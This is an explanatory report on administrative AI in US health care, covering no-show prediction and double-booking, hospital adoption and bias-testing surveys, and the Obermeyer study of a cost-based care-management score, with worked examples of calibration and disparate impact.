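# Administrative AI in health care: its effects on access to care and the gaps in its oversight

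## What administrative AI is and how a score becomes access to care

Administrative AI is software that helps run health care by predicting, ranking or deciding in booking, queues, billing, coverage and the allocation of services. The term excludes software for diagnosis and treatment. Some administrative programs use the kinds of statistical formulas that hospitals have used for decades. Others use machine learning, in which a computer works out its own formula from past records. A fast-growing share is generative AI, which writes text such as a billing code or a request to an insurer. Hospitals, insurers and public programmes use such software, and its output affects which patients see a doctor, how long they wait and who pays.

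A clinic's booking software might estimate how likely each patient is to miss an appointment, so that the clinic can offer the same slot to a second patient. Queueing software ranks the patients on a surgical waiting list. Coverage software checks a doctor's request for a scan against the insurer's criteria before the scan takes place, a step insurers call prior authorization. Billing software estimates whether a patient will pay, which helps the billing office choose whom to pursue and how soon. Allocation software searches a health system's whole patient list for the few hundred people who will get regular calls from a nurse.

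A tool is administrative because of how it is used, since its mathematics can be the same as a clinical tool's. The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025), a questionnaire for US hospitals, lists "propensity to pay" and the prediction of no-shows (booked patients who neither attend nor cancel in time) alongside the early detection of sepsis. Some tools are hard to classify. A forecast of which outpatients will be hospitalized concerns their health, but a health system that uses it to ration nurses' time is using it administratively.

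Patients seem to care whether a model is clinical or administrative. Respondents in *How patients distinguish between clinical and administrative predictive models in health care* (2024) were more comfortable with clinical models, and those who had experienced discrimination tended to be less comfortable with administrative ones. Paige Nong, a health policy researcher at the University of Minnesota, also worries more about administrative tools. In an interview for Tradeoffs' *Lots of hospitals using AI few testing for bias* (2025), she pointed out that clinical tools are subject to a regulator, malpractice liability and oversight by hospital quality staff. Scheduling and billing tools, which medical device law mostly does not cover, have far fewer of these safeguards.

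### From a patient's record to an appointment

A hypothetical patient has an appointment at a joint replacement clinic in six weeks. Her record shows two missed visits last year, her type of insurance and an address thirty miles away. These are typical of the data used to predict missed appointments. *Prediction without intervention*, a critique of fifteen years of no-show research, lists earlier no-shows, a long wait between booking and visit, distance, age and insurance type among the recurring predictors.

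To build a model, developers need past appointments with known outcomes. The clinic would like to know which patients need help to get there and which no longer want the appointment, but its records show only whether each appointment was attended, cancelled or missed. A woman whose lift fell through and a man whose knee got better have the same entry. That entry is a proxy label, the recorded quantity that developers train a model to predict in place of what its users care about.

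The model then turns the patient's record into a risk score, a number that estimates the chance of a future event. Suppose hers is 40%. That score has no effect on her until somebody sets a cut-off, the score above which the clinic treats patients differently. Alananzeh, Khabaz and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral and Engagement Predictors of Arthroplasty Clinic No-Shows*, found that the fifth of visits with the highest scores contained about 60% of all no-shows. A clinic that acts on that fifth misses about two in five no-shows and also flags patients who would have come anyway. The model does not determine what share of visits to flag, and a clinic with one person free to make calls might choose a twentieth.

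The same score can help or harm a patient, depending on how staff act on it. They could call her and arrange transport, or they could double-book her slot. Nong worries that when clinics double-book patients whom a model marks as unreliable, those patients get five minutes with the doctor and may end up avoiding care. Alananzeh and colleagues recommend supportive outreach, with safeguards so that prediction does not restrict access.

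Finally, the clinic records the result. If the patient arrives, finds a crowded waiting room and goes home, the clinic may well record another missed visit, which will raise her next score. A process is a feedback loop when a model's decisions change the data later used to evaluate or retrain it.

Other tools follow the same steps, but the details differ. UC Davis Health in California, for instance, built a model from health records and insurance claims to find patients who might benefit from a care manager. According to *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, the model was trained to predict unplanned hospital admissions or emergency visits in the following twelve months.

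### Calibration and disparate impact

Calibration and disparate impact both help in judging such a score. Calibration is how closely predicted rates match observed rates, overall or within a group. If it is good, about 40% of the patients with a score of 40% will be no-shows. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that does not mention a protected group produces a worse result for that group, whether or not anyone intended it. A well-calibrated score can still produce disparate impact. In an invented example, a clinic has 2,000 booked patients in two groups of equal size, and its model gives each patient a score of either 10% or 40%. The clinic double-books every patient with a score above 30%.

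| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Booked patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with a score of 40% (double-booked) | 100 | 300 |
| No-shows among them | 40 | 120 |
| Patients among them who attend a shared slot | 60 | 180 |
| Patients with a score of 10% | 900 | 700 |
| No-shows among them | 90 | 70 |

The scores are perfectly calibrated, since 40% of high scorers and 10% of low scorers in both groups miss their appointments. Yet 18% of group B keep their appointment and have to share it, compared with 6% of group A. If group B is a protected group, that is disparate impact. Better prediction at these two score levels would not remove it, because the scores are already right. Giving the same 400 people a reminder call instead of double-booking them would remove it, with little inconvenience to those who would have come anyway.

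Suppose instead that, among the high scorers, 70 of the 100 people in group A miss their visit but only 90 of the 300 in group B do. The model still looks accurate overall, because 160 of the 400 miss their visit, which matches the predicted 40%. But the true rates are 70% in group A and 30% in group B, so the model understates the risk in A and overstates it in B. As a result, 210 members of group B attend a shared slot, compared with 30 of group A. Only a check by group would reveal this. UC Davis Health ran one on its care-management score, comparing predicted with actual admissions and emergency visits by race and ethnicity, gender and neighbourhood. But even that check doesn't test whether admissions and emergency visits are a good measure of need, and a sick person who cannot get to a hospital will have none on record.

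This is a problem of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend and not merely what they specified. In the table's clinic, the model predicts accurately, the booking software follows its rule and the slots fill up, but patients who did everything right get a worse appointment. A badly chosen label can do the same kind of damage. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that a commercial score used past spending to stand for illness and so identified too few Black patients for extra care.

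### How many hospitals use the tools

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) gives the newest national figures. They come from 2,203 hospitals' answers to the association's 2025 survey, weighted to represent the country's nonfederal acute care hospitals. Of all hospitals, 81% used some form of AI, 77% used generative AI and 69% used predictive AI. Fifty-three percent used AI to help with scheduling, and the same share used it to simplify or automate billing. Generative AI suggested billing codes from patients' charts at 45% of hospitals and wrote prior authorization requests at 30%.

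Billing and scheduling were the fastest-growing uses of predictive AI in hospitals between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, among the uses covered in a September 2025 brief from ONC, the US government's office for health information technology. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, the share applying it to billing rose from 36% to 61%, and the share applying it to scheduling rose from 51% to 67%.

Those percentages leave out hospitals with no predictive AI, so they are not comparable with the 2025 ones. ONC reported that 66% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2023 and 71% in 2024. Multiplying the earlier percentages by these shares gives rough estimates for all hospitals. On that basis, use for billing rose from about 24% in 2023 to 43% in 2024 and 53% in 2025, while use for scheduling rose from about 34% to 48% and then 53%. This comparison probably overstates the increase from 2024 to 2025,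 because the earlier surveys asked about predictive models that show their results in or through the electronic health record, whereas the 2025 survey also counted tools outside the record and did not limit the scheduling and billing questions to predictive models.

In 2024, 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. Richwine and colleagues found that in 2025, hospitals whose health record system came from Epic, the market leader, were about 20 percentage points more likely to use either kind of AI than otherwise similar hospitals with another vendor. All these surveys went to hospitals, so they don't measure how much software insurers and public programmes use to decide on coverage.

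### How many hospitals test them

Two sets of figures on hospitals' testing of predictive models seem to conflict. Nong and four colleagues analysed the 2023 survey in a *Health Affairs* paper. McDill (2025) reports in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy* that 61% of the hospitals that used predictive models had tested them for accuracy and 44% for bias. ONC reports 80% and 73% for the same year.

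The gap comes almost entirely from what counts as testing. In the survey, hospitals reported whether their staff had evaluated all, most, some, few or none of their models on data from the hospital or its health system. ONC's totals include hospitals that tested only some or a few. Without those hospitals, its 2023 figures fall to 63% and 44%, close to Nong's result. Her paper very likely used this stricter count. The passage quoted from it in Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2025) refers to hospitals that "systematically evaluated" their models, and Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) say in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* that they counted hospitals testing most or all.

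| Share of hospitals using predictive models | Accuracy, 2023 | Bias, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nong and colleagues | 61% | 44% | | |
| ONC, all or most models tested | 63% | 44% | 71% | 57% |
| Everson and colleagues, all or most models tested | | | 66% | 53% |
| ONC, at least a few models tested | 80% | 73% | 82% | 74% |

The two strict counts for 2024 differ by a few points, perhaps because Everson and colleagues also included hospitals whose models are outside the health record. By either count, testing became more thorough between 2023 and 2024, but more than four in ten hospitals could not report that they had checked most of their models for bias. Some of them did not know; 21% gave that answer about bias in 2024.

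For administrative tools the stricter count is more useful, because a hospital that tests only some of its models may well test one for sepsis and never test the one for billing. The 2023 data offer indirect support for this. Hospitals that used models to predict inpatients' risks were more likely to report local testing than hospitals that used them for billing or outpatient follow-up, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Nong's team suggested that hospitals wrongly see administrative uses as lower risk. But the survey did not cover each model separately, so it shows less testing at hospitals with billing models without showing which of their models went untested.

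"Tested for bias" can also mean several things. The questionnaire's example is equal false positive rates across groups. In the invented clinic above, a false positive is a patient who attends despite a high score. Of the patients who attend, 7% in group A and 22% in group B are false positives, so the model would fail this test, but it would pass a calibration check in both groups. A hospital that ran either check could truthfully say it had tested for bias.

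The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that Nong's team cited cost, a lack of technical staff, no financial incentive, underestimated harm and a belief that nobody requires testing as reasons hospitals skip it. Capacity matters too, since ONC found that in 2024, 76% of system hospitals that used predictive AI tested its accuracy locally, compared with 41% of independent ones. Researchers have also paid more attention to clinical work than to administrative work. Stanford Medicine's *The 1 trillion problem AI still can't yet solve* (2026) describes a new benchmark of 135 administrative tasks, such as appealing an insurer's denial, which a Stanford team built because most health care benchmarks deal with diagnosis and medical questions.

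### What hospitals buy them for, and what they have gained

Hospitals buy these tools to save staff time, fill expensive slots and collect what they are owed. Operating rooms are the obvious target. *Development and Evaluation of an Operative Case Length Prediction Model* (Rosenthal, Perron and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that a room costs $36 to $37 a minute. If a scheduler allows too little time for an operation, later patients wait and staff work overtime, while allowing too much leaves the room empty.

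Duke's models predicted the length of operations 13% more accurately than human schedulers, and the hospital had used the new model on more than 33,000 cases, according to Duke Health's *Algorithm Improves Accuracy of Scheduling Surgeries*. At the University of Pennsylvania, Rosenthal and colleagues tested their model on 8,728 past operations that were not used to train it. Its average error was 40 minutes, compared with 52 for the estimate built into the health record, and the share of operations that overran their forecast by more than an hour fell from 13.8% to 9.7%.

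These findings do not yet show that better forecasts save money. Duke's overtime figure, about $79,000 over four months, is what the hospital "could potentially" save (Medical Xpress, 2023). The Pennsylvania comparison was retrospective, so it did not change any schedules. When the same hospital began using a forecasting tool called ORACLE daily, its Center for Healthcare Transformation and Innovation reported a 5 percent improvement in accuracy over one year.

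The best evidence of a real effect comes from a randomized trial of 683 surgical patients, summarized in *Artificial Intelligence in Operating Room Management*. Patients waited less and spent less time in hospital before surgery when a model estimated how long their operations would take. The time between operations did not change, so the trial shows a benefit to patients but does not show that operating rooms were used more fully.

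When a model predicts missed appointments, the result depends on what the clinic does with the score. *Prediction without intervention* cites a review in which three trials of phone calls to patients picked by a model had a median relative risk of 0.61, meaning that the patients called were about 39% less likely to miss their visit. *From prediction to practice* found no such benefit at a hospital that tried this for MRI scans. The no-show rate was 21.9% among high-risk patients whom staff tried to call and 22.0% among those they did not. Staff reached only 158 of the 274 people they called. The no-show rate was 18.4% among those who answered and 26.7% among those who did not, but people who answer the phone may be more likely to keep appointments anyway.

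## Choosing patients for extra help by predicted cost

Care management programmes give extra help to patients who have several serious illnesses, see many doctors and are repeatedly admitted to hospital. This help can include regular calls from a nurse, reserved primary care appointments and someone to coordinate their treatment. It is expensive, so a health system can offer it to only a small share of its patients and has to choose which ones.

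Ideally, extra help would go to the patients who would gain most from it. But nobody can observe how the same person would do both with a nurse's help and without it, so health systems usually assume that the sickest patients gain the most. Illness has no single agreed measure either, so the companies that sell risk scores mostly predict spending instead. Insurance claims, the bills that doctors and hospitals send to insurers, record spending for every patient.

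Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one such score in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published in Science in October 2019. They did not name it, but Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* identified it as part of Impact Pro, which Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group, sells to hospitals. The software uses a year of a patient's claims data, including age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. It does not use race. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply scores of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used scores by how well they predicted cost.

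### What one hospital's records showed

Outside researchers can rarely examine a commercial score closely, but Obermeyer's team had the scores from a large academic hospital, the data used to calculate them, and records of the patients' later health and medical bills. They studied primary care patients enrolled between 2013 and 2015 under contracts that made the hospital share the financial risk of their care. Of these patients, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. Their average age was 51. All had insurance, 71% commercial and the rest Medicare.

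The hospital automatically put forward for enrolment any patient who scored above the 97th percentile. For anyone above the 55th percentile, it sent the patient's primary care doctor background data and asked the doctor to consider enrolment.

At the upper cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. In tests, Black patients also had higher blood pressure and cholesterol, and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, than White patients with the same score. Using earlier trials and long-term studies, the team estimated that the difference in blood pressure implied a 7.6% difference in death rates, and that the difference in blood sugar implied a 30% difference.

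The team then simulated how much this affected who was put forward. They replaced White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% figure is a good measure of how large the gap was, but Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019) went too far in presenting it as the share that an unbiased algorithm would select. The swaps behind the figure relied on how ill the patients actually were, which a score can only estimate in advance, and they never brought in a sick White patient from below the cut-off. A realistic replacement score would probably change the selection by less.

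### Accurate about cost, wrong about need

The score predicted spending well for both Black and White patients. Among patients with a median score, Black patients later had average costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. A hospital that checked whether the score was calibrated to cost for each race would have found almost no cause for concern.

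The problem was that Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had less spending on inpatient surgery and specialists, and more on emergency visits and dialysis. Lack of insurance cannot explain this, since everyone in the sample was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble arranging transport, time off work and child care. They also point to Black patients' lower trust in the health system and to how doctors perceive them. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, patients were more likely to accept recommended preventive care when the doctor was Black.

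An invented example shows how accurate predictions can produce an unfair selection. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $1,000 of spending a year in group A and $750 in group B, and a model predicts everyone's spending exactly. A programme admits anyone whose predicted cost is at least $6,000. A person in group A qualifies with six conditions, but a person in group B needs eight, because seven bring the predicted cost to only $5,250.

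As in the double-booking example, better prediction would not help. Hiding group membership from the model does not help either if its inputs include past bills, which already reflect group B's lower spending. At any given score, people in group B have a third more conditions than people in group A (1,000 divided by 750). Obermeyer's team measured a similar gap, 26%, at the 97th percentile.

The programme could fix this by setting a separate cut-off of $4,500 for group B, but that would treat people differently by group. It could instead rank everyone by number of conditions, which would apply the same rule to both groups.

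### Retraining on other labels

Obermeyer's team tried the second approach by training three new models on two-thirds of their data and testing them on the remaining third. The models had the same kind of inputs, again without race, and differed only in the label. The first predicted total cost. The second predicted what the team called avoidable cost, meaning spending on emergency visits and hospital stays. The third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

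| What the model predicted | Share of all patients' total costs | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the selected group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, but none did badly on the others. The models differed more in whom they selected, with the share of Black patients nearly doubling from the first row to the last. A developer who compared the models only on overall accuracy could easily conclude that the choice of label matters little.

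The result for avoidable cost makes sense given how the two groups used care. Black patients averaged 0.35 emergency visits a year, compared with 0.19 for White patients, but had fewer outpatient visits. A label that counts only emergency and hospital care leaves out routine spending, which was lower for Black patients.

Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, but they did little to correct the original score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random among those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, while picking those with the highest predicted number of conditions would have given 26.9%.

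That does not show whether doctors would have chosen better or worse without a score, because the score had already shaped which patients they considered. Rayid Ghani, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Nature that audits should always compare an algorithm's decisions with those made by people. In his team's unpublished comparisons in public health, criminal justice and education, the algorithms were biased, but less so than the people.

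### When the programme is supposed to save money

According to Government Technology, UnitedHealth defended the model by saying the study had confirmed it to be "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." That seems like the right design for a programme meant to save money. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) points out that some developers use cost as a stand-in for health, while others deliberately look for expensive patients to reduce total spending. Obermeyer and colleagues also called the choice to predict cost reasonable. Hospitals in these contracts bear part of the cost of care, and a nurse could save them the most money by helping the patients with the largest future bills.

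But a large bill is not necessarily one that a nurse can reduce. Suppose a programme has one place left and three candidates, with these invented figures for the coming year:

| Patient | Total cost | Emergency and hospital costs | Chronic conditions | Hospital stays a nurse would prevent, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man with well-controlled haemophilia, on very expensive drugs | $300,000 | $2,000 | 1 | 0 |
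| Woman with long-standing heart, lung and kidney disease | $70,000 | $40,000 | 8 | 0.2 |
| Man with newly diagnosed diabetes whose insurer has refused to pay for his medication | $12,000 | $9,000 | 2 | 0.6 |

Ranking patients by total cost gives the place to the man with haemophilia, for whom a nurse can do very little. Ranking by avoidable cost or by number of conditions puts the woman first, and ranking by benefit puts the man with diabetes first. If hospital stays cost about the same for everyone, choosing him also saves the most money.

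So even a hospital that cares only about its budget has a reason to train its model to predict avoidable cost rather than total cost. Obermeyer and colleagues note that care management saves money mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, while it increases spending on primary care and help at home. In their experiment, the model trained on avoidable cost found about 15% more of the avoidable spending than the one trained on total cost, and it selected one and a half times as many Black patients.

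The label "avoidable" is optimistic because it covers all emergency and hospital spending, whether or not a nurse could have prevented it. *Heart Failure's First Shock and Nurse-Led Chronic Care* (2026) studied patients in a nurse-led programme for chronic illness. In the higher-risk groups, those who enrolled saw cardiologists more often and kept up better with their heart medication, but their use of emergency rooms did not change meaningfully. Such a programme may well be worth having, but a hospital that chose patients for it by their expected emergency costs might not get the savings it planned on.

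Heavy users of care also differ greatly in how much they gain from extra help. The Health Care Hotspotting trial randomly assigned patients with very high use of health care to standard care or an intensive follow-up programme after they left hospital. *Estimation of heterogeneous principal effects under principal ignorability* (2026) reanalysed the trial, focusing on patients who would take part if offered the programme. It estimated that about three-quarters of them benefited, by widely varying amounts, and that the rest did not. All of these patients would have ranked high on past use, so that ranking could not have distinguished those who would benefit from those who would not.

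The most direct evidence for choosing patients by expected benefit comes from *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, a 2026 cohort study of people on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. A care management programme had prioritized some patients by predicted risk and others by predicted benefit. Patients prioritized by benefit later had meaningfully fewer emergency and hospital visits than those prioritized by risk. Staff reached and enrolled patients at similar rates in both groups, so the difference probably did not arise because one group was easier to contact. However, the study was not randomized, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

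Ranking by benefit found patients with a new diagnosis or medication, a recent insurance denial or a new need for social services, while ranking by risk found patients with many established conditions who were often already in and out of hospital. The study suggests that a hospital-based team may suit the higher-risk patients better. But without such a team, a programme that switches to predicted benefit could prevent more hospital visits while giving less help to its sickest patients. Better data cannot settle whether that is acceptable, because it depends on whether places should go to the people in most need or to the people the programme can help most.

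Predicted benefit can be biased too. Wang and Chen (2026), in *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning*, describe a planner whose historical data understate how much a disadvantaged group gains from a resource. If the planner uses those predictions to give both groups equal total benefit, the disadvantaged group may get more than its true benefits justify. If the planner instead corrects the predictions and then maximizes total benefit, most of the resource may go to the advantaged group, because more of its members have a lot to gain. Wang and Chen propose building fairness into both the prediction and the rule for allocating the resource.

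### How Optum and New York responded

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer's team contacted the developer. The company repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 people with commercial insurance, and also found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same scores, with 48,772 more active chronic conditions. The researchers and the company then kept the inputs and the training method but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the bias. However, they only recalculated scores and did not measure whether any more Black patients got a nurse or became healthier.

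In public, Optum was less accepting. It told Nature that the study's conclusion was "misleading" because the cost model was only one of several things meant to guide the selection of patients, the most important being the doctor's expertise. The enrolment figures above suggest that this expertise did little to correct the score. Massive Science later reported a different defence from an Optum spokesperson, who blamed one health system for using a cost-prediction tool incorrectly, in a way the company had never recommended. That is hard to reconcile with Optum's earlier statement that the cost model was meant to help select patients.

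Scores that allocate care fall outside medical device law, as Becker's *Regulatory Gap in Health Tech* explains, so state insurance and health officials took up the case. On 25 October 2019, New York's financial services superintendent and health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive, telling the company to show that Impact Pro was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. They called the results unlawful in New York whether or not anyone intended them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. There seems to be no public account of how the inquiry ended or whether Optum put the new label into its product.

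New York's later steps were broader but did not return to the question of which patients get extra help from a nurse. In November 2022, the state's Department of Financial Services sent health insurers a questionnaire about how they measure differences in health between demographic groups. HSF Kramer's *NY DFS Issues Industry Letter on Health Outcomes and Disparities* (2022) presents this as a sign of growing official interest. A later memo from the department required insurers to test AI and outside data for unfair discrimination. According to Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*, the memo dealt with underwriting and pricing, or whom an insurer covers and what it charges.

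### Cost labels and their replacements since 2019

Nobody seems to have counted how many care management programmes still choose patients by predicted cost. Researchers continue to build cost models, and for some purposes cost is the right thing to predict. *Healthcare cost prediction for heterogeneous patient profiles using deep learning models* (2025) presents a new model that uses insurance claims. One of its uses is risk adjustment, which pays health plans more for members who are likely to need expensive care. Accurate predictions help patients here, because a plan that is paid too little for its sickest members has a reason to avoid them.

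Past spending can mislead even in risk adjustment, because a formula based on it will pay health plans too little to look after groups that have had too little care. Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025), in *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, tested two corrections on data from 4.4 million people in Medicare. Both achieved fair spending targets for minority racial and ethnic groups without making the payment system less accurate overall.

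Some developers choose patients by predicting something other than cost. UC Davis Health, for example, predicted unplanned admissions and emergency visits. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* describes a Medicaid model that predicts cost as well as emergency and hospital visits for problems that were not emergencies, and checks both predictions by race.

The evidence that a health label reduces the racial gap is consistent, but not all of it is independent. Optum's national data are one separate source. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) used another, a national survey, and found that models trained to predict high spending had the same bias. Much of the later work reuses synthetic data that Obermeyer's team released. These are artificial records that imitate the hospital's real ones, which the team could not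 publish for privacy reasons.

In November 2026, *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* audited that dataset again. Read as a prediction of illness, the commercial score underestimated the number of conditions by 0.65 more for Black patients than for White patients. Of two new models, the one trained to predict health had a racial gap 0.47 conditions smaller than the one trained to predict cost. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a 2025 study, compared total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as prediction targets on public data, and the racial difference disappeared only with chronic conditions. Its method needed just 1,024 patients, which suggests that a hospital could compare targets before paying for a full model.

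A developer who has no good measure of health to predict can also change the model's inputs. Rode and Leida (2020) tested two cost-predicting scores sold by Milliman, which published their report, *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*. The scores ignore a patient's past costs and make little use of past procedure records. Among Medicare patients in the top 3% of scores, Black patients had an average of 21.5 chronic conditions and White patients of similar age had 21.7, so there was no sign of the gap that Obermeyer's team found.

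Leaving out some inputs can make a model's selections fairer even when its target is biased. Obermeyer's later *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* seems to rule this out. As quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), it warns that a model with a biased target will be biased whatever its inputs, which is too strong. In the invented example above, suppose the model is given only the number of conditions, and the two groups are the same size at every level of illness. It then predicts the average of the two groups' costs, $875 per condition, for everyone. Both groups now pass the $6,000 cut-off at seven conditions. The model is worse at predicting cost, since it overestimates group B's spending and underestimates group A's, but it selects people more fairly. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) found the same effect in the released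 hospital data. When only a cost label is available, leaving out some predictors can make a score both fairer and better at finding people with at least three chronic diseases.

However, Milliman's test cannot show that its design would have prevented the bias in Obermeyer's hospital, because the lower spending on Black patients that caused that bias was missing from Milliman's data. In the age-matched sample, Black and White patients had almost the same number of recorded conditions (9.4 and 9.3), but Black patients' care cost more ($978 a month, compared with $915). The test also misses any illness that no doctor recorded, as Rode and Leida acknowledge.

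Unrecorded illness is the main weakness of health labels as well. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) looks at a model that predicts whether a doctor has diagnosed a patient with diabetes. Because people who rarely see a doctor often go undiagnosed, the model underestimates diabetes in every group, most of all among Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. A count of the chronic conditions in medical records has the same flaw. The blood tests and blood pressure readings that Obermeyer's team used show more accurately how ill someone is, but only for patients who come in to have them taken.

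Some states use software to identify medically frail adults on Medicaid from their records. *Redesigning Medicaid frailty algorithms*, published in 2026, found that existing versions miss most adults with functional disabilities, and that the gaps are larger for Black, Native American and rural patients. It proposes accepting more diagnoses as evidence, using records shared between health systems and no longer requiring a doctor to certify each case. It estimates that these changes would identify more people in every group and narrow the racial gaps, although differences between rural and urban patients of the same race would remain.

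## Booking appointments by predicted no-shows

Patients miss about 23% of outpatient appointments on average, according to a review of 105 studies cited in Khalilpourazari and Hashemi Doulabi (2026), *Stochastic Appointment Scheduling with Patient-and-Time-Dependent Probability Distributions*. The clinic still pays its staff for the empty slot, which someone on the waiting list could have used. Many clinics respond by overbooking, or double-booking some of their slots.

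Clinics that use predictive overbooking choose which patients to double-book based on each patient's predicted chance of missing a visit. *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) describes the method as two pieces of software that run in sequence. A machine learning model estimates how likely each patient is to attend. An optimizer, a program that searches for the best schedule by some stated measure, then uses those estimates to assign patients to slots.

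### What the optimizer minimizes

The usual measure is the schedule's cost, a weighted sum of the time patients spend in the waiting room, the time the doctor sits idle and the time the doctor works past the end of the session:

C = a × (W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ) + b × I + c × O

W₁ to Wₙ are the waits of the n patients, with zero for anyone who does not come. I is idle time, O is overtime, and the weights a, b and c set how much a minute of waiting, idle time and overtime each count. Nobody knows in advance who will come, so the optimizer searches for the schedule with the lowest average C across all possible combinations of attendance, weighted by the predicted chance of each combination.

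The optimizer tends to group patients who have a high risk of missing their visits, even though the formula doesn't refer to race or income and weighs every patient's waiting time equally. A hypothetical clinic has three 20-minute slots for four patients, two of whom must share the last slot. Two of the patients have a 10% chance of missing the visit, and the other two have a 40% chance. Everyone who comes is on time and needs exactly 20 minutes.

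| Patients who share the last slot | Chance that both attend | Average minutes of waiting, of overtime and of idle time (each) |
|---|---|---|
| Both 40% patients | 36% | 7.2 |
| One 40% and one 10% patient | 54% | 10.8 |
| Both 10% patients | 81% | 16.2 |

The three averages are equal in each row because the clinic has three slots and, on average, three of its four patients will come. Booking the two patients with a 40% chance of not showing up into the same slot is best on every measure, so the optimizer will do it whatever the weights are.

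Delays also spread to later patients. Shanklin and colleagues give an example with five patients in four half-hour slots. If both patients in the shared slot come, one waits half an hour and the next patient also starts late. The doctor catches up only when someone misses an appointment, so the optimizer puts a third patient with a high no-show risk right after the shared slot. Of the two patients predicted most likely to attend, one never waits and the other waits only if all three high-risk patients come.

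A shared slot is more productive for the doctor. When two patients who each have a 40% no-show chance are booked into the same 20 minutes, the chance that neither comes is 16%, compared with 40% if only one is booked. The doctor sees an average of 1.2 patients per slot instead of 0.6.

Double-booking is worse for a patient who attends. There is a 60% chance that the other patient also comes. If both come, one waits 20 minutes while the doctor sees the other, an average of 10 minutes each. Her average wait is therefore 6 minutes (0.6 × 10), compared with none in a single-booked slot. Patients who stay away do not wait, so a wrong prediction delays only people who kept their appointment.

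The number of slots to double-book depends on the weights. Adding the second patient cuts the doctor's average idle time from 8 minutes to 3.2 and creates 7.2 minutes of waiting. Leaving aside overtime and later patients, that lowers C only if the clinic values an idle minute at more than 1.5 minutes of a patient's time. Someone has to choose that ratio, because it can't be derived from attendance data. The formula also leaves out the benefit to the second patient of getting an appointment at all, which matters a lot at a clinic with a long waiting list.

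The same arithmetic applies to the invented clinic described earlier, whose scores were perfectly calibrated. In that clinic, 60 people in group A and 180 in group B attended a shared slot. If those people wait an average of 6 minutes in each group and nobody else waits, the average wait among everyone who attends is 0.4 minutes in group A and 1.3 minutes in group B.

### A racial gap in one clinic's data

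In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2019) looked for this effect in the records of a large specialty clinic where Black patients were more likely than other patients to miss appointments. The data covered about 40,000 appointments at an outpatient clinic on the US East Coast (Jercich, *Study*), where about 60% of patients were White and 30% Black (Healthcare Brew, *Black patients wait longer to see their doc*, 2023). With state-of-the-art scheduling, Black patients disproportionately got the shared slots and the slots right after them, and they waited about 30% longer than other patients.

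The attendance records were real, but the 30% is best understood as an estimate of what a standard predictive overbooking system would do with these patients. Samorani and colleagues describe the clinic as the case that motivated their work, and they tested their methods on both simulated and real data. Healthcare Brew went further, reporting that the clinic itself used the algorithm. *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, generalized the finding to doctors' offices and other facilities, which one clinic's data cannot support. The gap would presumably be smaller at a clinic that overbooks less, or where the groups' no-show rates are closer. The 30% is also a relative figure, so it would add only 3 minutes to a 10-minute wait.

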